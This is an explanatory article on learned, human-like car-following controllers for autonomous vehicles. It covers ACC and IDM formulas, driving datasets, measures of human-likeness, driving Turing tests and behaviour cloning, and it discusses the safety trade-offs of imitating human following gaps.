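# Human-like learned car-following controllers for autonomous vehicles and their safety trade-offs

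## The car-following task and the controllers used before learning

Car following is the part of driving in which a vehicle stays in its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. A car-following controller is a rule, usually implemented in software, that does this for an automated vehicle. Many times a second, it sets the vehicle's acceleration based on its speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Engineers have written such rules as formulas since the 1950s, first to simulate traffic and later to run adaptive cruise control. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also trained neural networks on recorded driving to produce the acceleration, and in the late 2010s they added reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Many of these learned controllers aim to drive as a person would, but a controller that does so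 also copies the person's following distances, some of which are too short for a sudden stop.

### State, action and update

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the task out in a compact form. The state, meaning everything the controller knows at a given moment, consists of three numbers: the follower's speed v, the relative speed Δv (the leader's speed minus the follower's) and the gap s. The action is the follower's acceleration a, which they confine to between −3 and 3 m/s² because the accelerations in their recorded driving support that range. The leader's speed comes from outside, and the controller has no influence on it. Time advances in steps of 0.1 s, and at each step three lines of arithmetic give the next state:

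new v = v + a × 0.1

new Δv = leader's new speed − new v

new s = s + (old Δv + new Δv) / 2 × 0.1

Suppose the follower drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the leader holds 23 m/s and the gap is 30 m. The controller sets an acceleration of −1 m/s². After one step, the follower's speed is 24.9 m/s, the relative speed has gone from −2 to −1.9 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.195 m to 29.805 m. The controller then receives the new state and sets the next acceleration.

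This point-mass model leaves out the engine, brakes and tyres, so the car achieves whatever acceleration the controller requests immediately and in full. Real cars respond more slowly. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) list time delays, actuator lag, road slope and wind among the factors a production system must handle. They also cite track tests in Sweden in which cars under adaptive cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 s to respond to the car ahead. The three lines above include none of these effects, so they don't test whether a controller can handle them.

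### Gap, time gap, time to collision and jerk

The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, 30 m in the example. Many papers call it "spacing". The time gap is the gap divided by the follower's speed, here 30 / 25 = 1.2 s. It is the time the follower would take to reach the leader's bumper if the leader stopped instantly and the follower kept its speed.

Time headway is similar to time gap but also includes the length of the lead car. With a leader 5 m long, the headway in the example is 35 / 25 = 1.4 s. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamical Modeling Framework for Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control*, add the vehicle length when they compute the headway of steady traffic, but they also use "time headway" for a control setting that is multiplied by speed to give a bumper-to-bumper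 distance. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) defines headway as the time between two vehicles passing a fixed point but calculates it from the bumper-to-bumper distance, which gives the time gap. The difference is 0.2 s at 25 m/s and 1 s at 5 m/s, so a reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which quantity each one used.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before contact if both cars keep their present speeds. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, which is 30 / 2 = 15 s in the example. Researchers usually pick a threshold and count the moments below it as dangerous. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) reports that these thresholds range from 1 to 3 s, well below the 15 s in the example.

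TTC is finite only while the follower is faster than the leader, so a safety score based on TTC alone can rate a dangerously short gap as harmless. If two cars travel at 25 m/s with 6 m between them, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, but the time gap is only 0.24 s. Suppose the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes one second to react before braking equally hard. In that second the follower covers 3 m more than the leader, which leaves a gap of 3 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s. The cars collide half a second later.

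*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) examines 745,540 frames of car following from aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2% of them, the follower was no faster than its leader, so TTC gave no reading. Laughter then calculated what would happen in each frame if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower kept any positive acceleration for one second before braking at the same rate. The cars would have collided in 7.6% of the frames without a TTC. Unlike the 51.2%, this figure depends on the three assumed values (the leader's braking rate, the follower's braking rate and the one-second delay), which Laughter treats as assumptions to vary.

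Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and engineers use it as a measure of discomfort. If the controller in the example commands −1.0 m/s² at one step and −1.3 m/s² at the next, 0.1 s later, the jerk is −0.3 / 0.1 = −3 m/s³. The point-mass update does not limit jerk, so a policy (the learned rule that turns states into accelerations) could switch from full acceleration to full braking within one step, a jerk of −60 m/s³.

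### Adaptive cruise control

Most drivers who have used a car-following controller have used adaptive cruise control (ACC). Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed, and ACC adds a forward sensor so that the car also slows for a slower vehicle ahead. Mitsubishi began selling the first such system in 1995, according to *Car-Following Models*, a review of the field by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023).

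The driver chooses a set speed and a time gap. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for ACC, treats the set speed as the highest speed the system may aim for and allows time gap settings from 0.8 to 2.2 s. A time gap of 1.5 s corresponds to 37.5 m at 25 m/s and 15 m at 10 m/s. The system regulates speed when no vehicle is in range, and regulates the gap to match the chosen time gap when it is behind a slower vehicle. According to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, the system brakes to a limited degree and may alert the driver when the car ahead slows quickly or another car cuts in. The 2018 standard does not require a response to stationary or slow-moving objects, and the draft fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, which ISO has put to a member ballot, keeps that exemption.

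Early designers considered keeping a constant distance between cars, which would have packed them tightly at high speed. Korbmacher and colleagues recount that studies in the mid-1990s ruled this out because lines of cars following that rule lack basic stability. A constant time gap works better and gives the follower the same time to respond at every speed.

Shang and Wang write the two modes as two short formulas. In speed control the acceleration is proportional to the difference between the set speed and the present speed. In gap control it is

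a = k₁ × (s − τv − η) + k₂ × Δv

where τ is the chosen time gap, η the distance to keep at standstill, and k₁ and k₂ are gains that fix how strongly the car reacts to an error in distance and to a difference in speed. Take τ = 1.5 s, η = 2 m and, for round numbers, gains of 0.1 and 0.5. A follower at 25 m/s with a 30 m gap is 9.5 m too close, so at equal speeds it slows at 0.95 m/s². If it is also closing at 2 m/s, it slows at 1.95 m/s².

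Shang and Wang's model blends the formulas for the two modes smoothly around a switching distance that grows with speed. The model is a reconstruction, because manufacturers keep their control logic secret and researchers must infer it from measured driving. Shang and Wang also note that commercial systems tend to hold larger time gaps than typical human drivers.

### Formulas for human drivers

The other family of controllers began as models of how people drive. In the General Motors models of the late 1950s, the driver accelerates or brakes, after a delay, in proportion to the relative speed. The driver therefore doesn't respond when both cars are travelling at the same speed, however short the gap, which is the same limitation TTC has. Later models added a preferred following distance.

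The best known of these is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives the acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (D / s)²]

with a desired gap D that depends on the situation:

D = s₀ + vT + v × c / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s₀ the gap at standstill, T the desired time gap, a the maximum acceleration, b a comfortable braking rate and c the closing speed. Zhu and colleagues use the leader's speed minus the follower's, so their last term has a minus sign. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how the acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. The first two terms in the bracket bring the car towards its desired speed, and the third slows it when the actual gap is small compared with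 the desired one.

Suppose a car using the Intelligent Driver Model is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a leader moving at the same speed. Its desired speed is 33 m/s, its time headway T is 1.5 s, its minimum gap s₀ is 2 m and its maximum acceleration a is 1 m/s². Because the two speeds are equal, the closing term is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 m. The speed term is (25 / 33)⁴ = 0.33 and the gap term is (39.5 / 30)² = 1.73. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.33 − 1.73, or about −1.06 m/s², and the car drops back gently.

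If the follower is instead closing at 2 m/s, and b is 1.67 m/s² as in the original paper, the desired gap rises to about 59 m and the acceleration falls to about −3.2 m/s². The same change roughly doubled the braking under the linear ACC formula but triples it under the IDM, because the IDM multiplies the closing speed by the car's own speed and then squares the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap.

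Under this formula, the car settles at a gap longer than its desired one. At a steady 25 m/s, the car still tends to accelerate towards 33 m/s, and this balances its tendency to brake only at a gap of 48 m. That is a time gap of 1.9 s for a driver whose T is 1.5 s. In slow, dense traffic, the steady gap is close to the desired gap, s₀ + vT.

Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free because of how it brakes for an obstacle. A car at speed v and distance s from a stationary object needs a constant deceleration of v² / (2s) to stop in time. With the smaller terms left out, the IDM brakes at the square of this required deceleration divided by b, the comfortable deceleration. At 20 m/s and 150 m from the obstacle, the car needs 1.33 m/s² and the model applies 1.06 m/s², so the required deceleration slowly rises. At 100 m, the car needs 2 m/s² and the model applies 2.4 m/s²,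 so the required deceleration falls. In both cases the braking moves towards b. At the same speed but 30 m from the obstacle, the car needs 6.7 m/s² and the formula gives about 27 m/s², well beyond what tyres can deliver. The collision-free guarantee depends on instant and unlimited braking, which a real car does not have.

In Peter Gipps's 1981 model, the follower computes two speeds at each step and takes the lower one. The first is the speed it could reach by accelerating normally towards its driver's desired speed. The second is the highest speed from which it could still stop behind the leader if the leader braked hard now and the follower responded only after its reaction time, plus some extra delay for safety. This second speed depends on the gap, both cars' speeds, how hard the follower's driver is willing to brake and how hard that driver expects the leader to brake. With equal braking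 rates, a reaction time of 1 s and a 2 m margin, the steady gap at 25 m/s is 39.5 m, which by coincidence is the IDM's desired gap in the case above. The model's weak point is its estimate of the leader's braking. Zhang and colleagues note that some combinations of this estimate and the follower's own braking can end in a collision.

### Why engineers wanted human-like following

These formulas are easy to check and analyse because they are short and most of their parameters have a plain meaning. There were two arguments for alternatives.

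The first aim was to make automated cars drive like human-driven ones. Zhu and colleagues expected the two to share the road for several decades. They reasoned that riders would be comfortable in a car that drove this way and would trust it to drive itself, and that surrounding drivers would understand and predict its actions. They also argued that uniform driving is a large factor in safety. The paper assumes all of this, and its experiments measure how closely a simulated car reproduces recorded speeds and gaps, without involving riders or surrounding drivers.

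The second was dissatisfaction with how well the formulas described drivers. Zhu and colleagues listed three faults. A few parameters cannot accurately capture such complex behaviour, a formula fitted to one set of drivers and situations does not generalise to others, and fixed parameters describe an average driver and do not adapt to the car's owner.

The first criticism has held up best, and newer data make it more precise. Both the IDM in dense traffic and the usual ACC rule increase the gap linearly with speed. Korbmacher and colleagues hold that people do much the same, with time gaps of 1 to 2 s. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* reports instead that the measured gaps of human drivers do not follow a single proportional rule across all speeds, while those of cars under ACC nearly do. If so, no choice of the time gap T will make a constant-time-gap rule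 match human driving at every speed.

The other two criticisms are weaker. A learned controller also depends on the situations in its training data, so generalizing to new ones is a problem for both kinds, and only a test can show which does better. An engineer can also adapt a formula to the car's owner by refitting it to that driver. Zhu and colleagues did this in their comparison, fitting the IDM separately to each of 20 drivers.

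### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and replay

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights. It passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. For car following, the inputs can be the three state values and the output the acceleration. The basic policy network of Zhu and colleagues has one middle layer of 30 units and about 150 weights, compared with the IDM's six parameters. To train a network, a program compares its output with the desired output, calculates which small change in each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The trained network can fit bends in the data that a short formula misses. But engineers can't interpret individual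 weights as they can T or b, and the training data do not constrain the network's output for states unlike any they contain.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without specifying the right action. The learner observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. It aims to maximise total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Zhu and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per 0.1 s step, so a reward one second ahead counts for 35% of an immediate one and a reward five seconds ahead for about half a percent. The learner adds random variation to its choices to find out which actions earn more reward, which is safe in simulation because crashes there harm no one. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), suits actions that vary continuously, such as acceleration. The policy's behaviour depends heavily on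 the reward. Even with the same network and algorithm, penalising any departure from a recorded driver's behaviour leads towards imitation, while penalising short gaps leads towards caution.

Researchers usually test both kinds of learned controller in a replay simulation. They take a recording of one real car following another and replace the follower with a simulated car that has the same starting speed and gap. The leader repeats its recorded motion while, at each step, the controller sets the follower's acceleration and the three-line update moves the follower. At the end, the researchers compare the simulated gaps and speeds with the recorded ones.

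The test is demanding because each step after the first starts from the state produced by the controller's earlier accelerations. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the follower by half a millimetre in the first step and, if nothing corrects it, by more than 11 m after 15 s. The test is also lenient, because the leader never reacts to the follower and brakes only as hard as it did in the recording, and no other car cuts in unless one did so in the recording. If the recordings contain no emergency stop, the test doesn't show how a controller would handle one, even if the controller matches every recording closely.

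## Recorded human driving and the measures of human-likeness

Researchers reuse the same few collections of recordings for both training and replay tests. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combines 80,908 stretches of car following from five public collections in one format. Zhu and colleagues trained their controller on a sixth collection, the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study.

### Six collections of recordings

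Two of the six datasets come from cameras above the road. For the Next Generation Simulation data (NGSIM), the US Federal Highway Administration filmed roads in California and Atlanta from high vantage points. For highD, RWTH Aachen University flew a drone over six roads near Cologne. A camera above the road records every passing driver, but only briefly. *FollowMe* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists about 500 m of road and 20 s of following per car for the NGSIM site on Interstate 80. Chen and colleagues report a longer average, above 35 s, for their NGSIM events, possibly because they dropped events under 15 s.

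The Safety Pilot Model Deployment (SPMD) and the Shanghai study put instruments in the cars instead. The US Department of Transportation ran SPMD in 2014 to test radio links between vehicles. Its drivers got no feedback from the instruments, so Chen and colleagues treat their driving as natural. In Shanghai, 60 people drove five instrumented cars for a total of 161,055 km between December 2012 and December 2015. This averages about 2,700 km per driver, enough to study individuals. Radar measured the distance and speed of surrounding vehicles, and four cameras filmed the driver and the road.

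The Waymo and Lyft collections were recorded by cars in the two companies' self-driving programmes, using cameras and lidar (laser range sensors). Both include automated cars as well as human drivers. The Lyft recordings show people following automated cars and automated cars following people, so a network trained on every follower in the collection partly imitates Lyft's software. Chen and colleagues suggest that the automated cars are also why Lyft has the longest time gaps of the five public collections.

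The last column of the table gives the number of events that Chen and colleagues extracted, except for Shanghai, where it gives the number that Zhu and colleagues selected.

| Collection | Recording method | Roads | Samples per second | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (Interstate 80) | Cameras above the road | Motorway in California | 10 | 1,930 |
| highD | Drone camera | Motorways near Cologne | 25 | 12,540 |
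| SPMD | Cameras and GPS in cars | Speeds mostly near 60 and 110 km/h | 10 | 40,905 |
| Shanghai | Radar, GPS and cameras in cars | Expressways and freeways | 10–50 | 2,000 |
| Waymo | Cameras and lidar on cars | City streets | 10 | 1,440 |
| Lyft | Cameras and lidar on cars | City streets | 10 | 24,093 |

A driving simulator can provide longer recordings. Mohamed and colleagues had 32 people follow a simulated lead car for about 50 minutes each. But they told the participants to stay between 50 and 200 feet (15 to 61 m) behind it, so the gaps reflect the instruction as well as the drivers' habits.

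### Extracting car-following events

Most of what a camera or radar records is not car following, so researchers filter the recordings. Chen and colleagues kept a stretch if the follower had the same leader throughout, the cars were at most 2 m apart sideways (which implies the same lane), and the stretch lasted at least 15 s. Zhu and colleagues allowed 2.5 m sideways and also required a gap under 120 m, to exclude drivers who were not reacting to anyone. An analyst then checked the results on video. Zhu's team picked 20 of the 60 drivers at random and 100 stretches from each, totaling 827 minutes, or about 25 s per stretch. Each stretch becomes a table of the gap, the two speeds and their difference at every time step.

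These rules overrepresent steady following in the data a controller learns from. When another car cuts in, the leader changes and the event ends. The seconds after the cut-in, when the gap may be very short, are kept only if the new pair stays together for 15 s, in which case they begin a new event. Chen and colleagues also remove highD events with an average speed below 2 m/s or a near-stop of more than 5 s, and they filter long stops out of the Lyft data.

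The recordings also contain measurement errors, which grow when researchers calculate acceleration from position. Suppose a car moves at constant speed and the camera misplaces it by 1 cm in a single frame. At ten frames a second, the calculated acceleration in that frame is wrong by 2 × 0.01 / 0.1² = 2 m/s², as much as fairly firm braking. At 25 frames a second, it is wrong by 12.5 m/s². Calculating jerk takes one more round of differences, so the same 1 cm error produces an error of 30 m/s³ at ten frames a second. highD's positions are accurate to within 10 cm, so position errors of 1 cm are possible.

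Chen and colleagues therefore smooth the data with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a polynomial curve to a few successive points and replaces the middle point with the value on the curve. For NGSIM, they start from a version that other researchers had already reconstructed. For SPMD, they compare the gap measured by the sensor with the gap implied by the relative speed, which exposes some of the bad readings. Smoothing flattens real peaks along with false ones, so sudden braking appears gentler in the data than it was.

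Hard braking is rare in these data. In the 827 minutes from Shanghai, the hardest braking is 3.65 m/s² and the average magnitude of the acceleration is 0.34 m/s². The limit of 3 m/s² that Zhu and colleagues set for their controller is still gentler than the hardest braking in their own data. The smallest gap is 16 cm, so no cars touched. It came from a driver whose group never had a time gap below 0.63 s, so the car was moving at no more than about 0.25 m/s, probably in a queue.

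The public collections are larger, but still small for studying crashes. Their 80,908 events, at 15 s each, total about 337 hours. A person who drives an hour a day takes about eleven months to drive that much, and most people go that long without a crash.

### Differences between drivers

Zhu and colleagues sorted their 20 drivers into two groups using k-means, which divides cases into a chosen number of clusters by similarity. They based the clusters on the mean and spread of each driver's speed, gap and relative speed. The group they labelled aggressive kept a mean time gap of 1.73 s and a mean gap of 15.9 m. The conservative group kept 2.28 s and 20.1 m, at a slightly lower average speed. If the 0.55 s difference in time gap held at 25 m/s, the conservative drivers would follow 14 m farther back.

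K-means returns as many groups as the researcher specifies, so the split into two groups doesn't show that drivers come in two types. The labels also describe only group averages, and the shortest time gap in the sample, 0.43 s, belongs to a driver in the conservative group.

The collections differ even more from one another. In SPMD and highD, time gaps cluster around 1 s, so the "aggressive" drivers of Shanghai apparently left more time than a typical driver near Cologne. Speed explains part of this difference. Drivers keep some distance even at standstill, and 2 m of it adds 0.2 s to the time gap at 10 m/s, the Shanghai average, but only 0.09 s at highD's typical 80 km/h. The comparison is also between a mean and the peak of a distribution, and a few very long time gaps can raise a mean well above the peak. Chen and colleagues suggest that local driving habits also contribute, but they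 did not test this.

"Human-like" therefore means little unless a researcher specifies the drivers, roads and speeds. A controller fitted to all 20 Shanghai drivers together would tend towards their overall mean of 1.94 s, which describes neither group. A controller fitted to highD might follow at half that time and could equally be called human-like.

### One-step error

The simplest measure takes each recorded state, asks the policy for an acceleration and compares it with what the driver did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the general form. With squared differences it is

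one-step error = (1/N) × Σ (policy's acceleration in state i − driver's acceleration in state i)²

where N is the number of recorded states. The measure is cheap to compute, and a network can learn by reducing it directly.

The main weakness of acceleration error is that drivers accelerate and brake very little most of the time. In the Shanghai data, a controller that always set acceleration to zero would be wrong by only 0.34 m/s² on average, yet it would hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle stopped. Small errors are even harder to interpret because the driver's acceleration in the formula is itself a noisy estimate.

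Two controllers can also have the same one-step error and behave very differently. Suppose both are tested on 10,000 recorded states, or about 17 minutes of driving at ten states a second. Controller A's acceleration is off by 0.1 m/s² in every state, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Controller B matches the driver perfectly except during one second in which the driver brakes at 3.2 m/s² and B does nothing. The squared errors add up to 100 for A and 102 for B, so both have a mean squared error of about 0.01. A's errors are harmless, but B fails to brake at the only moment in the recording when braking mattered.

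The measure also starts afresh from a recorded state every time, so it leaves out the build-up of errors that a replay exposes.

### Whole-trajectory error

After a replay, researchers condense the differences between the simulated and the recorded gaps into one number. Chen and colleagues use the mean square error:

MSE of gap = (1/N) × Σ (simulated gap − recorded gap)²

Zhu and colleagues use the root mean square percentage error, which relates the errors to the size of the recorded gaps:

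RMSPE of gap = √[ Σ (simulated gap − recorded gap)² / Σ (recorded gap)² ]

Suppose the recorded gaps at three moments are 20, 15 and 10 m and the simulated gaps are 22, 15 and 8 m. The squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, so the MSE is 8 / 3 = 2.7 m². The squares of the recorded gaps add up to 725, so the RMSPE is √(8 / 725), or 10.5%. The RMSPE of speed is calculated the same way, using speeds instead of gaps.

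Both formulas give a 2 m error the same weight whether the gap is 40 m, where the error hardly matters, or 3 m, where it is most of the distance to a collision.

Both measures also leave out the direction of the error. Suppose a driver follows at a steady 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m. At the same speed, controller A keeps a gap of 28 m and controller B a gap of 16 m. Each controller has a gap MSE of 36 m², a gap RMSPE of 27% and no speed error. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs 20 m more than the leader to stop. The human driver stops 2 m behind the leader and controller A stops 8 m behind. Controller B hits the leader about 3.2 s after the leader starts braking, at a closing speed of 6 m/s.

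For this reason, Chen and colleagues report collisions alongside the gap error. In their tests, some networks with smaller gap errors than the IDM crashed where the IDM did not. Counting collisions helps, but the count includes only those that the recorded lead vehicles provoke.

A driver who followed the same leader twice would not keep the same gaps both times. Even a perfect copy of that driver would therefore show some error against a single recorded trajectory, and neither formula gives the size of that error.

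### Distances between distributions

One answer is to stop comparing moment by moment and ask whether the controller produces the same mix of behaviour as people do. The researcher collects all gaps, speeds, accelerations or jerks from both, and measures how far apart the two distributions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where p(x) is the share of human driving with value x and q(x) the controller's share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

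Suppose people spend 20% of their time at time gaps below 1 s, 60% between 1 and 2 s, and 20% above 2 s. A controller with shares of 10%, 60% and 30% has a divergence of 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.3), or about 0.058. A second controller with shares of 30%, 60% and 10% has the same divergence but spends three times as long below 1 s as the first.

Comparing distributions separately also ignores how the quantities are related. For example, a driver might spend half the time at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m and half at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m, keeping a time gap of 1.5 s throughout. A controller that swapped the two gaps would reproduce both distributions exactly, but its time gap at 30 m/s would be 0.5 s. A centimetre of camera error can dominate the recorded jerk values, so a comparison of jerk may reflect the smoothing filter more than the driving.

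In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found something close to these invented cases in practice. They built eight models of highway drivers and compared each one's traffic with highD. Three were rule-based and used the Gipps model, the related Krauß model or the IDM to control speed, with a separate rule for lane changes. Three were neural networks trained on highD: a plain network (MLP), one that outputs a range of possible actions (MDN), and one that weighs information about surrounding cars (attention). The other two picked accelerations at random. The table gives the KL divergence averaged over speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed, with the most human-like score first.

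| Driver model | Average KL divergence | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Random | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Random, stronger steering | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |
| MDN network | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Attention network | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Gipps | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |

By this measure, random driving is more human-like than the IDM. The five models with the best scores all crash in at least 45% of cases, while the three with the worst scores almost never crash. When Jiang and colleagues watched the simulations, they thought the three rule-based models looked most like the real traffic. These models probably score poorly because KL divergence heavily penalises a model that never does something people occasionally do, and rule-based cars behave too uniformly. The crash rates are not for car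 following alone, since the networks and the random drivers also steered.

### Realism and usefulness for training

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a robot or an automated car among simulated people, whom they usually choose for their realism. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested whether more realistic simulated people make better training partners.

They trained policies for an automated car in traffic generated by each of the eight driver models, then tested every policy in traffic generated by all eight, refitted to held-out highD recordings. They graded each measure of realism by its regret, which is 0 if the traffic model with the best realism score also produced the best policy and 1 if it produced the worst.

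The average KL divergence had a regret of 0.00 on the highway because it selected the MLP traffic, and a policy trained among those crash-prone cars did best overall. In a second task, in which a robot takes an object from a person's hand, its regret was 1.00. The Fréchet distance, another popular measure, compares the centres and spreads of two sets of compressed trajectories. Its regret on the highway ranged from 0.00 to 0.85, depending on the size of the network that compressed the trajectories. Training a policy in the same traffic it was tested in didn't reliably help either. In IDM traffic, the policy trained in IDM traffic did worse than five of the other seven policies.

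This supports the claim that no single realism score reliably identifies the best training partner. It is weaker evidence about which traffic is best for training a car that will meet real drivers, because no policy drove among people. Each policy's overall result is also an average over eight kinds of test traffic. In five of them the cars crash constantly, which favours policies trained among reckless cars. Such training isn't enough by itself, though, since the policies trained among random drivers did poorly.

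### Fit to an individual driver

If "human-like" means "like this car's owner", the test has to use recordings of a single driver. Video filmed from above the road is of little use because each driver appears once, anonymously and for about a minute at most. With the Shanghai data, Zhu and colleagues could train and test a separate controller for each of the 20 drivers. They trained each controller on 70 of its driver's stretches, about 29 minutes of driving, and tested it on that driver's other 30 stretches and on all 100 stretches from each of the other 19 drivers.

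The study's most accurate controller had an average RMSPE of gap of 18% on the driver it had learned from. Controllers trained on an aggressive driver had an error of 20% on other aggressive drivers and 24% on conservative ones. Those trained on a conservative driver had an error of 23% on other conservative drivers and 27% on aggressive ones. Driving style matters, but training on a driver's own data brings only a modest gain. For an aggressive driver, recordings of another aggressive driver worked almost as well as a driver's own recordings did on average.

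The 27% partly reflects the formula. Aggressive drivers keep shorter gaps, so the same error in metres is a larger percentage for them.

A controller that closely fits one driver also reproduces that driver's risks. Two controllers can each match their own driver to within 18%, and so score equally well, while one keeps a mean time gap near 1.7 s and the other near 2.3 s. The measure also does not account for changes in one person's driving, and the same person may follow more closely when late for work than on a Sunday.

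### Judgements by passengers and other drivers

All the measures so far compare numbers. Human-like control was meant to make the car feel familiar to people, so some researchers have asked people to judge it. They adapt Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a person in conversation with it could tell it from a human. In the driving version, the judge sees or feels how a car moves and says whether a human or a machine is driving.

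In the largest test with passengers, Cascetta, Carteni and colleagues (2022), in *Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?*, interviewed 546 passengers in Italy. They rode in Level 2 cars, in which software can steer and control the speed while a human driver supervises. Without seeing the driver, passengers had to say whether the human or the software had just braked, accelerated or kept the car in its lane. In most conditions their answers were no better than guesses. They did better with moderate braking and with lane keeping above 100 km/h and in heavy congestion, where 62 to 69% of answers were correct. Of these two actions, only braking is part of car following.

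*Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) tested a longer ride in a more automated car. Its 69 participants rode in the back of a Level 4 car, which can drive itself without supervision within a limited area, with a drape hiding the driver's seat. After each of three stages of a 3.4 km loop on public roads, they judged whether the driver was human or AI, or said that they were not sure. They recognised the AI more often than chance, but their judgements were at chance level when a human drove. A whole stage, with junctions and traffic lights, offers more clues than a single manoeuvre, which may explain why this car failed to pass as human-driven when the Italian ones mostly did.

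Observers outside the car have even less information for telling Autopilot from a human driver. In *Turing in the Driver's Seat*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues showed 769 people 60 clips of a Tesla changing lanes, filmed from the car behind. Autopilot made half of the lane changes and a human driver made the other half. Across more than 34,000 answers, viewers chose "Autopilot" for 50.2% of the Autopilot clips and 49.5% of the human ones, and the correlation between answer and truth was 0.01. But each clip lasted five seconds and showed a completed lane change, so the result provides little evidence about how a car holds its gap.

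Judges learn more when they can provoke a reaction from the other car. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026) linked two driving simulators. Thirty people drove on a motorway alongside a car controlled by either a person in another room or a driver model. They merged with the car, followed it past a truck and crossed lanes with it, then rated its realism from 1 to 7. They believed that every other car was computer-controlled. The team counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "machine" and 5 to 7 as "human", and left out the 4s. Of the remaining judgements, 67% were correct.

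Participants rated the model as significantly less realistic than the human driver and judged which was which correctly 67% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' conclusion that participants could not reliably tell the two apart. The published breakdown also appears to have its headings swapped, since it lists 108 ratings for the human driver, who made only 90 drives. With the headings exchanged, participants judged the human to be human in 68 of 79 cases (86%) and the model to be human in 40 of 77 (52%). Many of the complaints were about merging, with 15 of the 30 participants remarking that the model's car had failed to merge and had continued along the shoulder or vanished, partly because of a technical fault.

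The sensible pass mark for a model is the rate at which real human drivers are judged to be human in the same test, because that rate varies a great deal between tests and is never 100%. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), 69% of viewers identified a human driver as human from a video of a car cutting in. A model that convinces 65% of viewers in that test is nearly as convincing as a person, but the same score would be a clear failure in the linked simulators.

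The researchers disagree about what should follow if people can't tell an automated car from a human-driven one. Cascetta and colleagues suggest that automated cars could be allowed on the road if they are indistinguishable in everyday conditions and their safety is guaranteed. Stanton and colleagues instead conclude that an automated car should display that it is driving itself, because other drivers who don't recognise it may misjudge what it will do when the software reaches its limits and hands control back.

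The proviso about safety is important in car following because a passenger cannot reliably feel a dangerous gap. Behind a leader at constant speed, a controller that keeps a time gap of 0.5 s gives as smooth a ride as one that keeps 2 s. A passenger in the back seat behind a drape could rate both controllers as perfectly human, and would feel the difference only if the leader braked hard.

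## Neural networks trained to copy drivers' accelerations

The most direct way to make a controller human-like is to train a network to output the acceleration that the driver chose in each recorded state. Researchers call this supervised imitation or behaviour cloning. It needs only recordings, with no simulator or reward, so the network never drives during training. This means training takes few resources, but it also causes the method's main faults.

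### Learning from recorded pairs

Each row of the training data pairs a speed, relative speed and gap with the driver's next acceleration. Training reduces a loss, usually the squared one-step error between the predicted and actual acceleration.

A made-up network with a single weight shows how the training program reduces the squared error. Suppose acceleration = w × Δv and w is 0.3. In one recorded state, Δv is −2 m/s and the driver braked at 1 m/s². The network outputs −0.6 m/s², so the error is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × 0.4 × (−2) = −1.6, so increasing w slightly reduces it. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises w by 0.05 × 1.6, to 0.38. For the same state, the network now outputs −0.76 m/s², and the squared error falls to 0.058. In a real network, the program adjusts all the weights at once in this way, using the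 average slope for each weight over many states.

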